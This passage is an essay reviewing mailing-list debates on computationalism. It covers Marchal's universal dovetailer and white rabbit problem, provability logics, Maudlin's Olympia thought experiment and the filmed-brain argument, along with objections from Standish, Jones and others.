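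These data streams bring back the White Rabbit problem. Some continue the quiet room you are sitting in, and others describe a white rabbit looking at its watch. You should expect to see the strange continuations unless the measure gives them very little weight. Standish could start from equal weights on strings, but Marchal can't choose weights for convenience because he claims that COMP already determines them.

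After Marchal asked members to summarise their favourite theories, Finney (2005) took the easier course in *UD + ASSA* and assumed a measure from the start. His "UD" is the universal distribution, which favours short programs, not the universal dovetailer. He took this distribution as his account of reality and ASSA, roughly, as his account of our place in it.

Marchal hoped that the white rabbits would cancel out. In the physicist Richard Feynman's version of quantum mechanics, one adds up an amplitude for every path a particle could take. Amplitudes can be negative, so two paths with amplitudes of 1/2 and −1/2 add up to zero. Marchal wrote that white rabbits might disappear because they are "terribly numerous" and meet their "minus white rabbits", rather than because they are rare. But ordinary counts of computations are never negative, so a second program that shows you a rabbit makes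 seeing one more likely. To get cancellation, Marchal first has to obtain something like quantum amplitudes from COMP, which is much of what he set out to explain.

### Can copying replace randomness?

Standish objected to COMP itself because he holds that creative minds need true randomness, which no Turing machine can produce. A program can print a long sequence that looks random, but the sequence isn't random, because the program is a short description of it. He therefore calls computationalism strictly false in chapter 1 of *Theory of Nothing*, but in chapter 4 he accepts Marchal's reading.

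The two had argued about this on the list about three months before the book came out, in a thread called "Artificial Philosophizing". Standish had pointed out that a dovetailer generates every random string, but a Geiger counter has to select one. On 9 February 2006 Marchal replied that nothing would need to select a string, because the dovetailer could copy you each time it generates a digit. After ten digits there would be 1,024 copies, and each would have seen one particular string, just as each traveller has one diary.

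Standish answered on 10 February, Sydney time. He had written a smart reply but deleted it when he realised he had misread "copy" as copying someone in on a conversation. He conceded that Marchal was "quite right" if one assumes COMP, but still doubted that a Geiger counter works like that. Stephen Paul King, another member, found it incoherent to apply process words such as "copy" to things that are supposed to be changeless.

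Marchal's reply shows that a computationalist can account for events that nobody inside the process can predict, so such events don't refute COMP. They don't support it either, since the reply assumes COMP. It is also unclear why creativity should need true randomness. A fixed program can produce digits that no practical test distinguishes from coin tosses, and a composer or a mathematician would presumably do as well with those.

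Standish was not objecting to thinking machines. He told Marchal that his own computer could do more than a Turing machine. Marchal said it would need a quantum generator attached. Standish replied that he had one, "called a keyboard", because the computer can collect randomness from the irregular timing of his typing. He suggested air disturbing the spinning disks as another source.

The more serious disagreement was over whether minds are more fundamental than matter. As Standish described it, Marchal assumes numbers and minds and derives matter from them. Standish thought that minds depend on matter, that the properties of matter depend on minds, and that all of it exists because numbers do. He called this a "strange loop", a phrase he traced to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He came to this view because he could not eliminate the anthropic principle as a separate assumption,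 though he said he would dearly love someone to show him how.

### What a machine can prove about itself

Marchal's second route to physics is to ask what an ideal machine could prove about itself. He calls this interviewing the machine.

In a message of 21 July 2006, Marchal described the two theories of arithmetic he uses. Robinson arithmetic contains little more than the rules of addition and multiplication. It can prove that the first ten odd numbers add up to 10 × 10, but not that the first n odd numbers always add up to n × n. Its theorems are still enough to encode everything the universal dovetailer does. Peano arithmetic adds induction, the rule that if something holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every number. Robinson arithmetic can represent every step of a Peano machine's reasoning but cannot prove all the same theorems. Marchal compared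 this to emulating Hitler's brain, which he said would not give you Hitler's beliefs.

Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent machine like the Peano machine can't prove its own consistency. The machine can, however, prove that if it is consistent, it can't prove its consistency. In 1976 the logician Robert Solovay gave complete rules for two logics of provability, in which Bp means "the machine proves p". G covers what the machine can prove about its own proving. G* covers everything that is true about its proving, so the statements in G* but not in G are truths about itself that the machine can't prove.

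To represent a first person, Marchal borrows a definition of knowledge from Plato's *Theaetetus*. The machine knows p if it proves p and p is true. For predictions he uses a different definition:

p is certain if Bp and not B(not p).

The second half requires that p hold in at least one continuation. Marchal includes it because a state may be a dead end, with no continuations, and every proposition then holds trivially in all of them.

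Marchal then restricts p to statements that the dovetailer can verify, namely that some number passes a checkable test. The resulting logic includes a rule that if p is true, it is certain that p is possible. In 1974 the logician Robert Goldblatt used the same rule to translate a minimal form of quantum logic into ordinary modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. In quantum logic, "A and (B or C)" need not equal "(A and B) or (A and C)". Suppose A means that an electron's spin is up, B that it is left, and C that it is right. "B or C" covers every state, so the first expression is equivalent to A. The second is never true, because no state is both up and left, or both up and right.

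Marchal found three candidates for a quantum logic inside arithmetic. He did not know whether any of them violates Bell's inequality, a limit on correlations between distant measurements that real particles exceed. He also did not know whether his results counted for or against COMP. He identified sensations with truths about the machine's measurements that it cannot communicate. This was the closest he came to answering Mikes about the taste of vanilla. It may explain why a machine couldn't put the taste into words, but it doesn't distinguish vanilla from chocolate.

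Standish compares Marchal's route with his own derivation of quantum mechanics in sections 7.4 and 7.5 of his book. He assumes that observers find themselves in time, whereas Marchal's logic of knowledge already contains an irreversible order, which Marchal interprets as subjective time. Standish gets much further into physics, reaching complex amplitudes and the form of Schrödinger's equation. Marchal's logic deals only with certainties, so it can't yet describe an electron that is measured as "up" two times in three. But Marchal builds on theorems that other logicians had proved, while Standish introduces complex numbers with little argument. Marchal's interpretation of those theorems is the doubtful part of his route, because they give no reason to think that "provable and consistent" is what a physicist means by "certain".

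## The main dispute: does a mind need a physical machine?

The first seven steps of Marchal's argument do not rule out materialism. If no computer ever runs every program, your experience can still depend on the one brain you have.

Marchal calls a universe "robust" if it can run the universal dovetailer for ever. He complains that it is ad hoc to suppose ours is too small, which seems harsh. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, programs with exactly a thousand binary digits, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A program that spelled out one human brain would be far longer than a thousand digits. The dovetailer might produce people sooner through a short program that generates a whole universe, but that would take an enormous number of steps.

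Marchal could also appeal to Occam's razor and argue that if arithmetic already contains every computation, there is no need to assume a physical universe. But the razor only removes unnecessary assumptions, and in a small universe matter would determine which programs run, and therefore which experiences anyone has. Marchal intends his eighth step to show that matter can't determine even this.

The target of that step is physical supervenience, the thesis that conscious experience cannot differ without a difference in physical activity. Marchal published his argument against combining this thesis with computationalism in 1988, and the American philosopher Tim Maudlin independently published a similar one a year later. In autumn 2006, list members mainly debated Maudlin's argument.

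### Maudlin's lazy machine

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argued that three claims can't all be true:

- Any machine that runs a certain program on a certain input has a certain experience, such as a toothache.
- Nothing has an experience unless it is carrying out a computation that isn't trivial.
- Two systems with exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experience, if any, during that period.

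The last claim, physical supervenience, implies that placing an object near a system can't start or stop the system's toothache if the two never interact. Maudlin then asks how little a machine can physically do while still running the program.

He starts by imagining an ordinary computer, Klara, made of clockwork. Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, each full for 1 or empty for 0. A real toothache program would be immense, but the earlier program for adding one to a binary number is enough to show the construction. Given 1011 (eleven), Klara empties the last two troughs and fills the one before them, leaving 1100 (twelve).

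Maudlin rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them. If Klara visits a trough twice, he puts a second trough at the later place and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together. A simple arm can now do Klara's work by sweeping along the row, without ever checking whether a trough is full. For this sum, it knocks out two plugs and then pours in some water.

The arm gets the right answer only because Maudlin built it for this input. Given 1000 (eight), it would still empty the last two troughs and fill the one before them, leaving 1100 instead of 1001 (nine). A device that makes the same movements whatever the troughs contain isn't calculating anything, so a computationalist will say it feels nothing.

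Maudlin next adds a float at each trough, set at the level the arm should find there. A chain connects each float to its own copy of Klara. A wooden block holds each copy still at the corresponding point in the program. If the level is wrong, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that Klara takes over while the arm stops. The three-step sum needs four Klaras, one for each step and one to carry on after the arm has finished. If the input is 1000, the first float drops, and the first Klara fills the trough and correctly leaves 1001.

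Maudlin calls the assembly Olympia, after the automaton in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*. Olympia gives the right answer for every input, so it runs the program. But on input 1011 the floats, chains and Klaras all stay still, and only the arm moves, exactly as before. If this were the toothache program, the computationalist would have to say that the arm feels nothing when it moves by itself but has a toothache when it moves beside motionless machinery.

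To answer the objection that so much extra machinery must make some physical difference, Maudlin leaves it all in place and hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each Klara. The metal touches nothing, but if a chain ever pulled out a wooden block, the gears would now jam. Olympia therefore no longer runs the program, and the toothache should stop. In another version, the chains slowly rust until they are too weak to pull out the blocks. From then on the toothache should be gone, although nothing has ever pulled on a chain.

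The conflict comes from counterfactuals, facts about what a machine would have done had its input been different. Which program a machine runs depends on these facts, but according to physical supervenience, consciousness depends only on the machine's actual activity. Maudlin keeps physical supervenience and rejects computationalism. He allows that a brain of silicon chips or water pipes might be conscious, since signals would really pass between its parts. Marchal instead keeps computationalism and gives up physical supervenience.

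### The filmed brain

Marchal's argument removes machinery, whereas Maudlin's adds it. In 2004 and 2006 Marchal still relied on Maudlin's idle Klaras, but in November 2008 he wrote a version for the list that he thought didn't need them. In *MGA 2*, Marchal (2008) gives a woman called Alice an artificial brain made of logic gates, flattened between two glass plates, with beams of light for wires. She is dreaming that she is talking to a caterpillar on a mushroom. Marchal chooses a dream because it needs almost no input or output. A camera films every flash of light in her brain during the dream.

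Later Alice's brain runs through the same dream, but some gates have broken. A projector throws the film onto the glass, so that light arrives wherever a broken gate should have sent it. If only one gate fails, the rest of the brain carries on as before, and it's hard to believe that Alice would stop dreaming. But then more gates fail, until none work and only the film is left, playing on the glass.

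Marchal (2008), in *MGA 3*, then removes the film's movement. He imagines a planet where people set the frames beside a railway, each with a lamp, so that train passengers see a moving picture. He argues that Alice's dream can't depend on whether anyone is watching, so the train can run empty. An empty train doesn't affect her dream, so he removes it too, along with the lamps. If her dream depended on the projected film, it would now depend on a row of still pictures in the dark. Marchal concludes that it never depended on physical activity.

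He also argues that a hole in the film leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, because no part of a film acts on any other part, so you can enlarge the hole until no film remains. This doesn't follow, because any one of a hundred lamps can go out without affecting the others, but the room is dark when they have all gone out.

A materialist can also object before the argument reaches the train. Light from one gate originally made the next gate fire, and the film breaks that connection, so perhaps Alice stopped dreaming at some point while the gates were failing, but it is hard to say when. Kory Heath, another list member, illustrated the difficulty with the Game of Life. Suppose a computer works out a history containing conscious creatures and stores it. On a second run, it applies the rules to half of the cells and copies the others from the stored history. Is a creature with half its brain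 in each group conscious? Papaioannou asked what would be wrong with saying that the copied half was conscious as well. Meeker was willing to say that Alice's dream arises from the film, though he thought the dream's meaning came from the outside world.

### The replies of September and October 2006

George Levy thought Maudlin had cheated, because Maudlin has to know in advance what Klara will do in order to build the arm. Levy compared this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that seems to get useful work out of a gas without using energy, until physicists account for what the demon has to know. "The machine is now Maudlin!" Levy wrote on 2 October. His objection explains how anyone could make such a simple machine, but not why the toothache should depend on the machine's history. Maudlin could die before anyone switched the machine on, and if experience depends only on what is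 happening now, his earlier work is irrelevant to whether there is a toothache.

Two days later Papaioannou set out four possible responses. Computationalism might be false. Minds might not depend on physical activity, which he took to be Marchal's view. A recording might be conscious. Or the idle machine might somehow make the system conscious. He wrote that the challenge was to decide which of these ideas were the more absurd and see what was left.

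Papaioannou had some sympathy for the idea that recordings could be conscious, and had already taken it much further. On 3 September he suggested that a universe with a single electron, lasting for a nanosecond, could implement every computation. A clock illustrates the reasoning. If its first four ticks stand for 1011, 1010, 1000 and 1100 in turn, the clock goes through every stage of adding one to eleven in binary. Under a different interpretation, the same four ticks could stand for four moments of a toothache.

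This is useless for doing sums, because whoever writes the table must already know the answer. Papaioannou agreed that a practical computer can't work this way. But he thought conscious programs were different because they don't need an outside interpreter, so one physical process could support any number of minds at once.

Marchal replied that Papaioannou was mixing up two problems. One is whether every piece of matter implements every computation, which he associated with Jacques Mallah and the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The other is Maudlin's problem, about a machine that everyone agrees is running a particular program. Marchal didn't believe that every piece of matter computes everything, because physics may limit how much any region can compute, while the dovetailer has no such limit.

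The two problems are more closely connected than he allowed. People usually deny that a clock can add because it lacks the right counterfactuals. It would have ticked the same way if the number had been 1000. If computationalists avoid Maudlin's argument by no longer requiring counterfactuals, they lose their best reason for saying that a clock can't add. In *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, Klein later found an important relationship between Maudlin's argument and arguments that ordinary objects implement far too many computations.

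Marchal wrote that tying every experience to every physical process would "kill comp", and Papaioannou asked why. One might reject computationalism because the result is absurd, or decide that minds exist in pure mathematics and don't need matter. Papaioannou pointed out that one could also accept the result. Every possible experience would then occur as long as at least one physical process existed, so matter would still be necessary, but only a very small amount of it.

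Marchal answered that even this was too much. He argued that computationalism together with physical supervenience implies that experience would occur with no physical activity at all, "not even the quantum void". Maudlin doesn't show this, because Olympia's arm still has to move, and he explicitly denies that a rock changes state just by sitting on a table from one minute to the next. To get from very little activity to none, Marchal needs his film argument, which a materialist can reject. In October Papaioannou still couldn't rule out that consciousness needs at least one quantum state somewhere, though he found this inelegant and had admitted that such a small physical reality would seem irrelevant to what anyone experienced.

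Nyman wanted to know which physical activity matters. If a toothache belongs to any activity that runs the right program, it's hard to see what the particular activity contributes. If it instead belongs to specific physical processes, replacing Klara with an arm might change or end it even if the program stayed the same. Nyman compared the Ferrari you drive in a dream with the Volkswagen you own. Like the Ferrari, a simulated car can't take you to a physical shop.

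Marchal replied that if a computer can simulate those specific processes, they're just more computation, and if it can't, computationalism is false. This leaves out the case Nyman had in mind, a process that a computer can simulate exactly without the simulation having the same experience. Marchal said that such a simulation would be a zombie, something that behaves like a person but feels nothing, and that zombies were possible if one gave up COMP. Anyone who believes in them should say no to the doctor. Nyman's suggestion therefore gives a materialist a clear reason to reject the starting point of Marchal's argument, but it doesn't refute the argument.

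### Do the idle parts do anything?

Meeker replied that Maudlin's argument works only in a classical world. In our quantum world, he wrote, the counterfactuals "are always realized with some probability". If Everett is right, in some branches a trough has the wrong level, a float moves and one of the Klaras starts up. The metal strip between the gears then matters, because the gears jam. Standish had reached a similar conclusion in *Theory of Nothing*, where he took the filmed graph argument to show the need for many worlds.

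In a footnote to his message of 3 September, Marchal had already rejected Standish's appeal to a multiverse. He argued that a computer can simulate quantum mechanics, so a multiverse doesn't take us beyond computation unless something in it makes us impossible to compute. One could presumably simulate all the relevant branches on one large classical machine, and then build an Olympia for that machine.

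With the many-worlds reply, the materialist also gives up the idea that experience depends on what is going on in your head, but keeps the idea that it depends on something physical. Maudlin ignored the blocked Klaras because they don't interact with the arm. A Klara running in another branch doesn't interact with this arm either, so if its movement helps to produce a toothache here, Maudlin's version of physical supervenience is false anyway.

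Jones thought a single universe was enough. In a part of his long essay dated August 2006, he argued that what a thing would do may already be part of its physical state. A wine glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody drops it. On this view, Olympia's physical state differs depending on whether its chains are sound or rusted, so its experience can differ too. Jones could therefore give up the claim that experience depends only on activity and still be a materialist.

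This is probably the best answer to Maudlin that anyone on the list gave, but Maudlin had anticipated the problem with it. Suppose every neuron in your brain fires in the same pattern on Monday and on Tuesday, but in between, a surgeon cuts a connection that carries no signal on either day. On Jones's view, you might be conscious on Monday but not on Tuesday. To avoid this, Jones suggested that thinking might depend on the program, counterfactuals included, while consciousness depended only on activity. But then running the right program isn't enough for consciousness, which is what Maudlin set out to prove.

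### Jones and the missing dovetailer

Jones's larger objection was that nothing can run in a world made only of numbers. Marchal had repeatedly told him that his own argument needed only arithmetical realism. On 23 October Jones replied that Marchal needed "a UD [universal dovetailer] which exists. Somehow, somewhere".

Jones agreed that mathematical truth is objective, but he denied that this requires mathematical objects. He argued that mathematicians agree because they follow the same rules from the same axioms, just as different computers get the same answer to the same problem. If a demon abolished all the numbers, no proof would change, because nobody checks a proof by inspecting the numbers themselves. The meaning of "exists" also depends on context, since helicopters exist, but not in Middle-earth. In mathematics, Jones thought, the word means only that something doesn't contradict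 the rest of mathematics.

He also distinguished a program from the process of running it. Most people who would say yes to the doctor would refuse to have their brain recorded on a tape and left in a filing cabinet. He argued that a timeless world of numbers could offer no more than such a tape. The digits also don't specify a program until some machine reads them. If that machine is itself only a number, it needs another machine to read it, and so on for ever.

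Marchal can answer the point about reading machines, because on his view a computation is a set of relations between numbers, which addition and multiplication fix without any reader. The filing cabinet example is harder for him to answer. The adding program, given 1011, stops after three steps, and this would be true even if nobody had ever built a computer. Jones can accept this as a consequence of the rules, but he denies that any adding has taken place. A similar statement would be true of a toothache program, and the question is whether its truth is enough for somebody to have a toothache.

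Arithmetical realism doesn't imply that a computation can be conscious without a physical machine running it. Saying yes to the doctor doesn't imply it either, because the doctor offers you a machine that runs. Marchal therefore needs step eight, which argues that if physical activity isn't what makes a running machine conscious, the experience must belong to the computation itself, which arithmetic already contains. This makes his answer to Jones only as strong as the argument about the film. Even someone who accepted that argument could follow Maudlin and give up computationalism instead.

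In the message Jones was answering, Marchal had also written that computationalism and materialism lead to a contradiction, though an "only epistemological" one. In Marchal's view, you can still believe in matter, but you can't connect it with anyone's experience, including a physicist's experience of reading a dial. Jones asked whether this was really a contradiction, since he remembered Marchal previously claiming only that matter was redundant.

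Jones was right to press the point. Matter is redundant only if arithmetic can explain what we see without it, and Marchal hadn't derived the measure that would eliminate the white rabbits. Jones argued that only some possible worlds are material and only those exist, so most white rabbits never appear. This doesn't explain why the material worlds should be the lawful ones, but it does give matter a role in explaining what we see.

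### Standish's second look

In *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, Standish (2016) doubted that replaying the film must recreate Alice's dream. A different dream would have produced a different film, so the film's contents depend on the original dream. Replaying it needn't produce the dream again wherever the projector is, and the experience may belong only to the original computation. Levy had similarly objected that Maudlin's knowledge was still in the machine.

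Philosophers had found other faults in Maudlin's version. In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle (1993) replied that Maudlin confuses an algorithm with the actual computations. Standish cites Colin Klein's objection that Olympia is a kind of oracle machine, which can look up answers without working them out. If so, Olympia may not be the sort of computer computationalists had in mind.

Standish's main conclusion combines Meeker's reply with Marchal's seventh step. He agrees that computationalism and physical supervenience conflict only in a single classical universe. In a multiverse the idle Klaras do run somewhere, so the conflict disappears and a materialist can escape step eight. But he argues that a multiverse also contains every possible human experience, which makes it robust. The first seven steps then apply, and they imply that matter has no influence on what anyone observes.

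This depends on the multiverse containing everything the dovetailer would produce. In a comment on Standish's blog post *Movie Graph Argument Revisted*, Telmo Menezes doubted that it does. Standish answered that many worlds realise every solution of Schrödinger's equation. In Everett's theory, however, the universe follows a single solution from a single starting state, and the branches are parts of that solution, so the multiverse may leave out many programs. Standish also concedes that the physical substrate could cause a "subtle departure" from the dovetailer's weights. Even a subtle departure would mean that matter influences what people observe.
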